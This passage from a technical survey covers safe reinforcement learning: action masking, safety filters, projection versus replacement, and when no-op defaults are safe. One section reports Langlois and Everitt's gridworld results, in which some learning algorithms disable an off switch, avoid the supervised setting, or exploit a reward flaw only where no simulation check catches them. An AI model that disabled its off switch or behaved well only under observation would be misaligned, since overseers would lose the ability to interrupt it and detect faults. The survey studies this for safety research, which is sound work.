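where η is the learning rate, E is the average over visited states, and A(s, a), the advantage, measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average. Adding up κ over the first T updates gives K. If all n actions start out equally likely, the probability of a in s\* after those updates is at most

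π(a | s\*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

The bound holds because the logit of a has fallen by K, while the changes to all the logits in a state add up to zero. Since the exponential curve bends upwards, the softmax denominator can't then be smaller than it was at the start. For a robot with four actions and K = 5, the probability of *open door* falls from 25% to at most 0.17%, or about one attempt in 600 steps beside the door.

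Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps, but the bound is exponential in K, which can grow more slowly. The formula for κ includes π(a | s), so each update causes less suppression as the action becomes rarer in the visited states.

An agent can learn to avoid invalid actions without a penalty. If the environment silently treats an invalid action as a no-op, that action is slightly worse than the best valid one whenever waiting delays a reward, and policy-gradient updates add up these small differences over millions of steps. A penalty makes the invalid action's advantage more negative, so the same updates should suppress it faster. On the larger μRTS maps, the agents without a penalty struggled because they found so little reward that there was almost no difference in value to learn from.

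#### Entropy regularisation

A common remedy for policies that settle too early is entropy regularisation, a bonus for spreading probability over many actions. The designer sets its strength, β. As an action becomes very rare, the bonus for keeping it eventually outweighs any disadvantage, so the probability can't fall below

exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ)))

where r_max is the largest reward in one step. With the settings that Zabounidis and colleagues used for their largest network, β = 0.002 and γ = 0.999, and a largest reward of only 1, this minimum is e^(−500,000). That is a worst case and the real probability stays far higher, but the guarantee is worthless at these settings. A larger β raises the minimum, but it also makes the agent act more randomly everywhere, so learning takes longer. Masking avoids this trade-off.

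#### Experiments in Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the theory in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Typically only five to eight are valid at a time, and an invalid action silently does nothing and earns no reward. The agent can use *descend* only if it is standing on a ladder down and has killed eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of *descend* in states where it is valid fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million steps. It stayed under 1% for more than 100 million steps and recovered only once the agent had reached enough ladders to relearn the action. With a mask, the probability stayed at roughly 50% or more. In MiniHack, a dungeon game, the probability of opening a door fell from 9% to below 0.1% without a mask.

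The next table shows the average score in Craftax after a billion training steps for three types of network: a simple feed-forward network, a recurrent network with a memory, and a larger hybrid. In some rows, the network also has a classifier that predicts which actions are valid.

| Training | Mask during the test | Feed-forward | Recurrent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | None | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
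| Mask | True mask | 30.4 | 38.3 | 45.6 |
| Mask and classifier | True mask | 28.7 | 38.1 | 48.8 |
| Mask and classifier | Predicted mask | 28.6 | 36.4 | 43.2 |
| Mask | Predicted mask, without a trained classifier | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Unmasked agents ended up within about 12% of masked ones, so in this game suppression mainly lengthened training. It could do more harm with a smaller training budget, or on a task where the agent never reaches the rare state often enough to recover.

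### When the mask is missing or wrong

Masking needs a list of valid actions at every step, which a simulator can usually supply but a physical robot often can't. The agent depends on this list because the gradient for masked actions is zero, so the agent never learns to avoid them. In one experiment by Zabounidis and colleagues, the masked agent's network gave *descend* a probability of about 30–50% in states where it was invalid, and only the mask prevented the agent from choosing it.

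The test in the bottom row of the Craftax table replaced the true mask with predictions from a network that had never learned to predict masks, so it doesn't prove that masked agents collapse without their masks. Such predictions can block valid actions as well as allow invalid ones. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask without replacing it, their agents still scored 17 to 34 points out of 40. On the 24×24 map, the agent wasted about 150 orders per game on unusable cells but still harvested with its other orders.

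Penalties look better in this comparison. On the 4×4 map, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 scored 40 without any mask and sent almost no orders to unusable units. Agents trained with a mask that was then removed scored 33.53 and sent about 81 such orders per game. A penalty also needs much less information, because the environment only has to report that an action failed, while a mask requires knowing in advance whether each action is valid. A small penalty is therefore a reasonable choice if a random agent often picks valid actions, as on this map, and no mask will be available later.

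Lassoued and colleagues give two reasons against penalties. A penalty lowers the reward, so comparing rewards makes a masked agent look better than it is. It also shifts the agent's learning from the task towards the rules. They propose leaving the reward unchanged and teaching the rules through an extra term in the training loss. This term is a constant times the total probability that the policy gives to invalid actions, so training pushes that probability down directly. Their experiments compare masking with no masking, so they don't show how well an agent trained this way would do once the mask is removed. The extra term also brings back the downward push on invalid actions that masking removes, so it might suppress rare actions again.

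Zabounidis and colleagues' classifier avoids this by separating the two kinds of learning. During training, the true mask controls the agent's choices, while the classifier learns to predict the mask from the same features that the policy uses. At deployment, the predicted mask can replace the true one. With the hybrid network, an agent using the predicted mask scored 43.2, just below the 43.9 of an agent trained without any mask. The benefit is therefore an explicit prediction that people can inspect and correct, rather than a higher score.

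The classifier was right 99% of the time, but this figure can be misleading. A classifier that always rejected *descend* would be right in nearly every state, but the agent could never leave the first floor. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore gave more weight to mistakes that would change the policy most. With a more conventional weighting, which treats all actions alike, the hybrid network scored only 21.2.

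#### Learning from forbidden actions

Seurin and colleagues start from a system that rejects dangerous actions but provides no mask. They add a yes-or-no signal that tells the agent whether the system rejected its action, and they change DQN so that it learns from this signal. The new training loss, the frontier loss, pushes the value of a forbidden action below the value of the *worst* valid action by a margin m:

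Q(s, forbidden) ≤ min Q(s, valid) − m

In the earlier example, the forbidden action was worth 0.891 and the worst valid action 0.882. With a margin of 0.1, the loss pushes the forbidden action's value down to 0.782 or less, and a network can learn this gap much more easily than the original 1% difference. The agent doesn't know which actions are valid in a new state, so a second network learns to predict this from past rejections. The loss applies only to actions that the system rejected, so a mistake by the second network affects how far a forbidden action's value falls but doesn't remove any of the agent's choices. Methods that delete actions need more care, because deleting a valid one can do permanent damage.

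The first experiment used a maze with five kinds of room. The agent had 15 actions, but only three worked in each kind of room, so an agent choosing at random would do nothing 80% of the time. Ordinary DQN reached the exit in about 20% of attempts. It typically mastered one kind of room and kept repeating forbidden actions in the others. DQN with the new loss chose far fewer forbidden actions and reached the exit much more reliably. In the second experiment, a text adventure with 46 possible commands, ordinary DQN solved the game about half the time, and the new loss helped there too. Both experiments compare the method only with ordinary DQN, so it isn't clear whether the method would beat a well-chosen penalty.

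The frontier loss relies on the assumption that the best policy never takes a forbidden action, because doing so leaves the agent where it was. This assumption does no harm if *wait* is a valid action, since the agent can choose it when staying put is best, for instance when a wheelchair is blocking a robot's way down the corridor. But if the designer has left *wait* out, a rejected action is the agent's only way to stand still, and the loss trains it to move instead.

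Some restrictions aren't worth learning. Lassoued and colleagues want their agent to learn the fixed rules of the factory, such as the order of operations in a job. But they handle random machine breakdowns with an ordinary mask, because a breakdown is an outside event and not part of how the factory works. Permissions can be of either kind. A robot can learn that it may never open the storeroom, but it can't learn a ban that applies only at night if it doesn't observe the time.

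## What the agent learns when its actions are replaced

Masking requires checking every action before the agent chooses one. A safety filter checks only the action the agent proposes, which makes it practical for a robot with a continuous range of speeds. But if the proposed action fails the check, the filter has to execute a different one, and the agent then learns from the results of an action it didn't choose.

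### Replacement and projection

The filter's check is again φ(s, a), which equals 1 for a verified action. Krasowski and colleagues pair it with a replacement function ψ(s), which supplies a verified action for each state. *Action replacement* executes a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise. ψ can be a failsafe controller or a random draw from all the verified actions. The failsafe controller only has to produce one safe action, but the random draw needs the whole verified set, which can take too long to compute on a moving machine.

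*Action projection* executes the verified action closest to the proposal:

a′ = arg min dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

The minimum runs over all candidate actions â. Projection needs a meaningful distance between actions, so it mostly suits continuous ones. Discrete actions such as *wait* and *open door* have no obvious distance between them.

Suppose the hospital robot's action is a target speed between −1 and 1 metres per second. Someone is walking ahead of the robot, and the filter can verify only speeds from −1 to 0.3. The failsafe action is to stop.

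| Proposed speed | Failsafe replacement | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | Any speed from −1 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0 | Any speed from −1 to 0.3 | 0.3 |

Random replacement gives the agent varied experience, although about 77% of the draws send the robot backwards. An untrained agent that proposes speeds uniformly at random fails the check 35% of the time. In all those cases, projection executes exactly 0.3 and failsafe replacement executes exactly 0, so with either method the agent sees a lot of one speed and less of the others.

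### Which action to record

After the filter has turned 0.8 into 0.3, the training program has to store a row of experience. Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to do it. All four use the next state and reward produced by the executed action, but they differ in which action they record and whether they subtract a penalty from the reward. For the table, we assume that driving at 0.3 from this state brings a total discounted reward of 5, that the filter doesn't intervene again, and that the penalty is 1.

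| What the program records | Learned value of 0.8 | Learned value of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 5 | No change |
| Proposed action, with a penalty | 4 | No change |
| Executed action | No change | 5 |
| Both (proposed with a penalty, and executed) | 4 | 5 |

"No change" is exactly true only if the program keeps a separate value for every action. In a neural network, an update for one speed also shifts the estimates for other speeds.

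If the program records the proposed action without a penalty, what the agent learns depends on the type of filter. With projection, a proposed speed of 0.8 gets the same value as 0.3, the verified speed that replaces it. If 0.3 is the best verified speed, the agent has no reason to stop proposing 0.8. With random replacement, 0.8 gets the average value of all the verified speeds. If that average is 3 and the value of 0.3 is higher, the agent learns to prefer 0.3 even though the program never penalised 0.8. With failsafe replacement, 0.8 gets the value of stopping.

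If the executed action is recorded, the network's value estimate for 0.8 is not directly updated. If the network overestimates that value, no direct experience will correct it, because the filter never lets the robot drive that fast in this state.

This choice also suits off-policy algorithms such as DQN better than on-policy ones such as PPO, because off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that something else chose. On-policy algorithms assume that their data come from the current policy, and here the 0.3 came from the filter.

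### Algorithms that ignore the filter

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put all such interventions into one model, the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one item to the ordinary MDP:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is executed in state s, given policy π

In Langlois and Everitt's model, P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, this equals π(a | s). With a filter, it is the probability that the filter outputs a. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the executed behaviour the empirical policy. The model also covers human overrides, worn-out motors and exploration noise. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, not only on the action proposed in the current state, it can also describe a supervisor who first tests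 what the agent would do in other states.

In their model the learning algorithm observes the executed action. They compared four algorithms:

- Q-learning updates each value with the reward plus the discounted value of the *best* next action. It converges to the policy that would be best if nobody modified anything.
- Virtual Sarsa uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not the environment executes it. It converges to the same policy as Q-learning.
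- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that the environment really executed. It takes account of future modifications but not of the one that may affect the present action. For some problems it has no stable solution.
- Evolution strategies try out altered policies and keep the changes that raise the total reward, so they take account of every modification.

Suppose the robot stands at a junction. The short route takes two steps, and the second passes a nurses' station, where a filter replaces *forward* with *wait* nine times out of ten. The long route takes five steps and has no filter. A delivery earns a reward of 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and for simplicity steps carry no penalty.

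Without the filter, the short route would be worth 10 × 0.9 = 9 and the long one 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56. With the filter, the value V of standing at the nurses' station satisfies V = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives V = 5.26, so the short route is worth only 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa assign it a value of 9, so the robot takes it and spends most of its time waiting. With Empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies, the short route scores 4.74, so the robot takes the long one.

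The result reverses if the training program records the proposed action instead. *Forward* at the nurses' station is then worth 5.26, because the row includes the times when the robot proposed *forward* but waited. Q-learning now treats the filter as part of the environment and takes the long route. Langlois and Everitt make the same point about one of their experiments, and add that Q-learning adapts this way only if the modification depends on what the policy does in the current state. Since most training programs record the proposed action, Q-learning in ordinary use probably does adapt to a filter, despite the theorem.

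The convergence proofs also assume that the environment executes every action in every state again and again. A strict safety filter breaks this assumption by design, because it blocks every action it can't verify.

#### The experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in three small environments. In the first, a supervisor may interrupt the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the second, the agent can drink whisky on the way to its goal, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later actions random. Both come from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, though Langlois and Everitt made the whisky task smaller and easier to learn.

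The third has a reward function with an exploitable flaw. The agent chooses between a simulated and a real version of a task, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. In the real version, a supervisor first runs the agent's policy in the simulation and aborts the task if the policy exploits the flaw there. An aborted task earns −3. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. The last column of the table gives the average reward, calculated from these rewards and the algorithms' learned policies.

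| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Average reward under the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | 2.7 |

An agent that did the real task without exploiting the flaw would earn an average reward of 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa exploited the flaw in both the simulation and the real task, and the supervisor kept aborting their runs. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, which had no supervisor. The evolution strategy behaved well in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task. Each algorithm ended with the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs.

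Langlois and Everitt say the two lowest scorers are arguably the best agents here, because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is faulty. That seems right for a supervisor who is looking for faults. But an algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores damage to itself, as the whisky test shows, so neither algorithms that ignore modifications nor those that adapt to them are better in general. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had suggested that on-policy algorithms adapt to modifications and off-policy ones don't, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores modifications.

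These environments are tiny, and the agent stores a separate value for every state and action. Robots need neural networks, and the evidence for those comes from benchmarks.

### The first benchmark of replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues were the first to compare all three methods on the same control tasks. One was to balance a pendulum upright, and the other was to hold a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The drone could move only in a vertical plane. All three methods used the same set of states from which the system could always be kept safe. They tested DQN, SAC, TD3 (an off-policy algorithm that outputs a single action instead of probabilities) and two versions of PPO, each with ten random seeds.

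No filtered agent violated the safety limits. Trained quadrotor agents without a filter had violation rates of 94% to 96% with continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC. The table shows the average reward of the filtered quadrotor agents after training. Rewards closer to zero are better. The program recorded the proposed action without a penalty.

| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
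| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

Replacement did best on average, but projection beat it with continuous PPO and masking beat it with TD3. With SAC, replacement scored −0.15 and projection −0.20. Failsafe replacement did better than random replacement with continuous PPO (−0.27) but worse with discrete PPO (−0.34).

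The filter also intervened much less often with random replacement. With SAC, it changed 5% of actions, against 52% with projection. One likely reason is that projection without a penalty gives a rejected action the value of its nearest safe neighbour, so the agent gains little by changing its proposals. Another, which Krasowski and colleagues noticed, is that projection tends to leave the system near the edge of the safe set, where few actions pass the next check. A few unsafe proposals in a row can leave almost no choice.

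The masking results for continuous actions are weaker evidence about masking in general, because they depend on a method that Krasowski and colleagues had to invent for this case. The method shrinks the whole action range to a smaller one with the same centre. For the hospital robot, the verified range of −1 to 0.3 would first have to shrink to −0.3 to 0.3. The method then multiplies every proposal by 0.3, so 0.8 becomes 0.24, and 0.2 becomes 0.06 even though it was already safe. The robot also loses most of its reverse speeds, although they were verified as safe.

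The choice of what to record mattered at least as much as the choice of method. The next table covers random replacement on the quadrotor and shows in brackets the share of actions that the filter changed.

| What the program records | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Proposed action, with a penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) |
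| Executed action | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) |
| Both | −0.36 (41%) | −0.38 (32%) | −0.21 (6%) |

Recording only the executed action harmed PPO, an on-policy algorithm, but not TD3, which is off-policy. With PPO, the filter had to correct more than 80% of the agent's actions, as one would expect if the agent never learns what happens to the actions it proposes. Krasowski and colleagues recommend recording the proposed action with a penalty where possible, and recording only the executed action just with off-policy algorithms.

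They also report that recording the executed action helps projection. In the final quadrotor results it helped TD3, DQN and SAC, but continuous PPO's score fell from −0.31 to −0.44. The pendulum task was too easy to separate most of the methods, and nearly every combination scored between −0.06 and −0.15. The two versions of PPO that used projection and recorded the executed action did clearly worse, scoring −1.14 and −0.52.

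Krasowski and colleagues advised against projection unless the designer already has a suitable set of constraints. Projection intervened frequently, and small numerical errors sometimes left the optimiser with no solution, so the system needed a failsafe controller anyway. However, both benchmark tasks reward the agent for staying near a point well inside the safe set, so caution reduces its reward very little. The results therefore couldn't show what happens when the best action lies right at the edge of what is safe.

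### Putting the filter in the environment or in the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) examines why projection causes trouble by comparing two ways of connecting the same filter to the learning algorithm. If the filter is part of the *environment*, the algorithm receives only its own proposals and their results, as when the program records the proposed action. If the filter is part of the *policy*, it becomes the last layer of the agent's network. The algorithm then learns the values of executed actions and calculates its updates by working back through the projection.

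Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best policies in the two set-ups have the same value. Any safe behaviour possible in one is also possible in the other, because at least one proposal leads to each safe action. A learning algorithm may still find a best policy more easily in one set-up than in the other.

#### Why the gradient disappears

TD3 trains a critic, which estimates the value q(s, u) of taking action u in state s, and an actor, which chooses the action. To improve the actor, the algorithm computes the slope of q with respect to u and shifts the actor's action in the direction that increases q.

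Projection interferes with this slope because it maps many proposals to the same action. The hospital robot's filter turns 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 all into 0.3. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. Suppose the agent proposes 0.8, the best speed is 0.1, and the value of driving at speed u is −(u − 0.1)². At the filtered speed of 0.3 the slope is −0.4, so the robot should slow down, but it would still drive at 0.3 if the agent lowered its proposal from 0.8 to 0.4.

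When the filter is part of the environment, every proposal above 0.3 has the same result, so a perfect critic gives them all the same value. Its slope at 0.8 is therefore zero, and the actor gets no signal to slow down. When the filter is part of the policy, the critic gives the correct slope of −0.4 at the executed speed. The algorithm then multiplies this slope by the rate at which the executed speed changes with the proposed one. That rate is 1 below 0.3 and 0 above it, so the product at 0.8 is −0.4 × 0 = 0.

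A real critic is a neural network and is never perfectly flat. It smooths over the corner at 0.3, so some slope can remain on the wrong side. In the other set-up, the multiplication by zero is exact, however good the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to be more harmful with the filter in the policy.

When an action has several dimensions, the agent may lose only part of the learning signal. If the action sets a forward and a sideways speed, and only the forward speed is limited, the algorithm can still improve the sideways speed. At a corner of the safe set, where two limits apply at once, the agent can lose the signal for both speeds.

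The two set-ups are equivalent for some algorithms. Markgraf and colleagues prove that A2C, an on-policy relative of PPO, makes identical updates in both. Its critic estimates the value of a state, not of an action, and the algorithm applies the policy gradient to the proposed action without differentiating through the filter. Aliased proposals still bring equal results, but the agent also samples proposals inside the safe range and can learn that those turn out better.

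#### Three remedies

The usual remedy with the filter in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

h = w × ‖u − u′‖²

Here u is the proposed action, u′ is the executed action and w is a weight. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.25 for proposing 0.8 and 0.01 for proposing 0.4, so the agent does better by moving its proposals towards the safe range. A constant penalty, like the one in the earlier benchmark, would be the same for both proposals, so the critic's value estimate would be flat between them.

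If the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty alone can't restore the learning gradient, which is still multiplied by zero. Earlier work added the square of the filter's correction directly to the actor's training loss. This moves the proposal from 0.8 towards 0.3, but the added term's gradient shrinks to zero as the proposal reaches 0.3, the edge of the allowed range, so the agent can get stuck there even though 0.1 would be better.

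Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that learns the discounted sum of all future penalties for each *proposed* action. The actor then follows the slopes of both critics, and the penalty critic's slope doesn't pass through the filter. The sum includes penalties for later corrections, so if driving at 0.3 makes another correction likely one step later, the penalty critic pushes the agent further inside the safe range.

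#### Results on four tasks

The experiments used a pendulum, a quadrotor, a robot avoiding three obstacles, and a building where the agent controlled a battery and heat pump to balance electricity costs against a comfortable temperature. Markgraf and colleagues did seven training runs per method and tested each on ten seeds. The table shows TD3's average return, where closer to zero is better. For each remedy, it gives the best result among four values of w.

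| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With direct loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, the filter worked better in the environment than in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the difference was small. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. With remedies, the order largely reversed. In statistical tests, at least one of the two improved policy versions always matched or beat the environment version with a penalty. The direct loss did better on the obstacle course, where the best safe action usually lies at the edge, and the penalty critic did better on the other three tasks.

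Results varied widely between runs, often by 10 to 20 points on the last three tasks. Picking the best of four weights also gives the remedies a slight advantage, since the plain versions had only one attempt.

A2C scored the same with the filter in either place, as the theorem predicts. On the obstacle course, it averaged −19.5 with no remedy, better than any version of TD3, and adding a penalty made its score slightly worse. On the pendulum, plain A2C failed badly, scoring −177, and adding the direct loss raised its score to about −7.

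Putting the filter in the policy also slows training, which took about 3.5 times as long on the obstacle course and 12 times as long on the quadrotor and the building, mostly because the program differentiates through an optimisation problem at every update. Markgraf and colleagues expect faster software to narrow this gap. The environment version doesn't change the learning algorithm and remains a sensible first choice, especially if a good penalty weight is hard to find. The policy version is worth the extra computation if the algorithm, like TD3, outputs a single action and the designer adds one of the remedies.

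These results make projection look more useful than the first benchmark did, but they don't overturn that benchmark's ranking, because Markgraf and colleagues didn't test replacement or masking.

A penalty can also make the agent worse at its task, even as it learns to avoid the filter. In the building, a penalty weight of 1 with the filter in the environment cut the corrections from about 17 per test episode to zero, but the return dropped from −16.1 to −23.1. On the pendulum, a weight of 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5.

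An agent can earn a good return while still depending on its filter. On the quadrotor, TD3 with the filter in the environment needed about 194 corrections per test episode without a penalty, and about 46 with a penalty weight of 2. The return was also higher with the penalty. Anyone who plans to remove or loosen the filter after training should therefore check how often it still intervenes.

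## When doing nothing is safe

A no-op does no harm if the agent can still keep the system safe afterwards. Checking that nothing has gone wrong yet isn't enough, because a system can be within all its limits even when no action can keep it there.

### The idle-step test

The *safe set* contains the states that violate no safety constraint. In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) write each constraint as a function g(s) that is zero or negative when state s satisfies it. For the hospital robot, g could be 0.5 metres minus the distance to the nearest person, so the safe set would be every state in which the robot is at least 0.5 metres from everybody.

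The *control-invariant set* contains the states from which some available sequence of actions keeps the system in the safe set indefinitely. Vaskov and colleagues call it the *viability kernel*. Suppose the safe set requires a robot to stay at least 0.5 metres from a person. A robot rolling towards someone at 1 metre per second from 0.51 metres away is in the safe set, but it is in the control-invariant set only if it can stop within a centimetre.

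Idling for k steps is acceptable if the system stays in the safe set throughout and ends inside the control-invariant set. Both conditions are needed, because the robot in the last example would meet the first if the idle step were short enough, and a robot that grazes a patient and then rolls to a stop in an empty stretch of corridor would meet the second. "Idling" here means running whichever of the four no-ops the designer has picked, and whether it is acceptable can depend on that choice.

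If the environment is partly random, both conditions have to hold for every disturbance the designer wants to cover. Where that is too strict, the designer can calculate a probability instead. The agent has no influence while a default runs, so the environment follows a Markov chain, as Riemer and colleagues point out:

p^β(s′ | s) = Σₐ β(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

Here β(a | s) is the probability that the default picks action a in state s. Following this chain for k steps gives the chance of failing the test. If every idle step has a 1% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 100 steps is about 63%.

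The designer also has to decide how large k can get. A rejected action causes a single idle step only if the agent's next choice is valid, but some agents get stuck repeating an invalid one. If nothing limits the number of rejections, the system has to be in a much smaller set of states, those from which the no-op alone keeps it safe forever.

The control-invariant set is often hard to compute. Vaskov and colleagues call the exact calculation intractable for their simulated vehicles, so they instead use the set of states from which one particular policy, hard braking, avoids any violation. Such a set always lies inside the control-invariant set, so a test based on it errs on the side of caution, as a safety filter does.

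### A car approaching a barrier

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 60 metres from a barrier across the road. It can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The safe set is every state in which the car hasn't hit the barrier. The control-invariant set is every state in which the car is at least v²/16 metres from the barrier, where v is its speed in metres per second. Each time step lasts half a second.

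The table compares three defaults: coasting (zero input, ignoring drag), holding a last command to accelerate at 2 m/s², and holding a last command to brake fully. Each cell gives the distance left and then the distance the car would need to stop.

| Idle steps | Coasting | Acceleration held | Full braking held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 m, needs 25 m | 49.8 m, needs 27.6 m | 51 m, needs 16 m |
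| 2 | 40 m, needs 25 m | 39 m, needs 30.3 m | 44 m, needs 9 m |
| 3 | 30 m, needs 25 m | 27.8 m, needs 33.1 m | 39 m, needs 4 m |
| 4 | 20 m, needs 25 m | 16 m, needs 36 m | 36 m, needs 1 m |

The car can safely coast for at most three steps. After a fourth, it is 20 metres from the barrier, and even full braking would only slow it to about 9 metres per second at impact. The fourth no-op therefore makes a collision certain more than a second before it happens. Uber's software held back braking for one second, the length of two of these steps, before the fatal crash of 2018.

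Holding the acceleration leaves only two acceptable steps. Holding full braking is acceptable for any number of steps, because the car stops after the fifth step with 35 metres to spare (assuming that a held brake command doesn't eventually put it into reverse). Holding a command to brake at 2 m/s², which is far too weak to stop the car in time, still gives the agent five steps instead of the three it gets from coasting.

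So "hold the last input" can be the best or the worst of these defaults, depending on what the agent was doing when its action was rejected. A designer who chooses it has to check the worst command the agent might have sent last. The example also has only one constraint, and if a lorry were close behind, the car could violate another by braking hard.

### An unstable system with a weak controller

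The second example is more abstract, but it can be solved exactly:

x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k)

One can think of x as how far a self-balancing machine leans from upright, in arbitrary units. Left alone, the lean grows by 20% per step. The control input u can be anything from −0.3 to 0.3, and the safe set runs from x = −2 to x = 2.

The strongest correction for a positive lean is −0.3. At x = 1.5 this is just enough to keep the machine where it is, because 1.2 × 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.5. If x exceeds 1.5 by e, even the strongest correction brings it to 1.5 + 1.2e, so the excess grows whatever the controller does. The same holds on the negative side, so the control-invariant set runs from −1.5 to 1.5.

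Suppose x is 1.4 and the system replaces the agent's action with a zero input. The lean grows to 1.68, which breaks no constraint. The agent then applies the full −0.3 at every step, but x still rises to 1.72, 1.76, 1.81, 1.87, 1.95 and then 2.04, which is outside the safe set. The mistake was the no-op, seven steps before the violation, but someone reading the log would probably look for it in the last few actions, even though each of those was the best available. With −0.3 instead of the no-op, x would have dropped to 1.38.

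An agent can safely idle for k steps in a row only if x is between −1.5/1.2ᵏ and 1.5/1.2ᵏ. The limits are ±1.25 for one step, ±1.04 for two, ±0.60 for five and ±0.24 for ten. Unlimited idling is safe only at exactly zero, and no real machine stays exactly there. Disturbances tighten these limits. If a draught can increase the lean by up to 0.1 at every step, the control-invariant set shrinks to between −1 and 1, and idling for one step is safe only within ±0.75.

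Holding the last input gives mixed results here too. If x is 1.4 and the last input was +0.3, holding it for one step takes x to 1.98. If the last input was −0.3, holding it keeps x within limits for 18 steps, but the machine swings through upright and leans the other way, and the 19th step takes x below −1.5.

### Zero input against held input

Schenato compared zero and held inputs for lost commands on this same one-variable system, but without limits on x or u. Each command has a probability ν of getting lost, independently of the others. The controller sends u = Lx, where L is a constant called the gain, and for each default Schenato derived the gain that minimises

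J = E[ Σ ( W x(k)² + U u(k)² ) ]

The sum runs over all time steps, W is the weight on error and U the weight on effort.

If control effort carries no penalty (U = 0), zero input is better than held input at any loss rate above zero that still allows the system to be stabilised. The best gain is then −1.2 at every loss rate, and it sends x to 0 in one step whenever a command arrives. The cost from x = 1 is W/(1 − νa²) with zero input, where a is the growth factor of 1.2, and the larger W(1 − ν²a²)/(1 − νa²)² with held input.

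The reason is that repeating an old command can overshoot. Suppose x is 1 and the command −1.2 arrives, so x becomes 0. If the link loses the next command, a zero default leaves x at 0. A hold default applies −1.2 again, which moves x to −1.2, and another loss takes it to −2.64. A controller used with a hold default therefore needs to make smaller corrections. At a loss rate of 50%, its best gain is only −0.375, so it corrects errors more slowly even when commands do arrive.

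The next table gives the lowest possible cost from x = 1, calculated from Schenato's equations with W = 1.

| Loss rate | U = 0, zero input | U = 0, held input | U = 10, zero input | U = 10, held input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 8.2 | 21.0 | 18.3 |
| 65% | 15.6 | 95.6 | 86.2 | 148.4 |

Holding the last command works better than zero input when control effort carries a heavy penalty and losses aren't too frequent, because the best commands are then small and change slowly. Near the critical loss rate of 69%, long runs of losses make holding overshoot again, so zero input works better.

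Casbolt, Jones and Esnaola (2019), in *Optimal Control of Systems with Multichannel Packet Loss*, use zero input as the default but give each actuator its own link, so a vehicle can receive its steering command but lose its drive command in the same step. They prove that the controller always performs worse if it doesn't find out which commands arrived. The proof covers only linear systems, but it is a decent argument for telling any agent when a default has replaced its action.

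A default can have a low average cost and still fail the idle-step test. At a loss rate of 50%, both strategies bring x back towards zero on average. But in one run out of 16, the link loses the first four commands, and x grows from 1 to 2.07, outside the safe set of the earlier example. No choice of gain can prevent that. Schenato's controller can still recover, because u has no limit, so a single command that arrives can correct any error. If u were limited to ±0.3, the controller could never correct an error above 1.5.

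Schenato also mentions a third option for actuators with some memory. The controller sends several planned future inputs in every message, and the actuator follows the plan if the next message doesn't arrive. This takes more bandwidth and computing power, but the default then fits the situation.

### Doing nothing as the reference point for side effects

Doing nothing has a second use, mentioned earlier with the robot carrying a heavy box: as a reference point for measuring side effects. A reward function describes the task but rarely lists everything the agent should leave alone, such as a vase on its route. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

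r(s, a) − β · d(s_next ; s_baseline)

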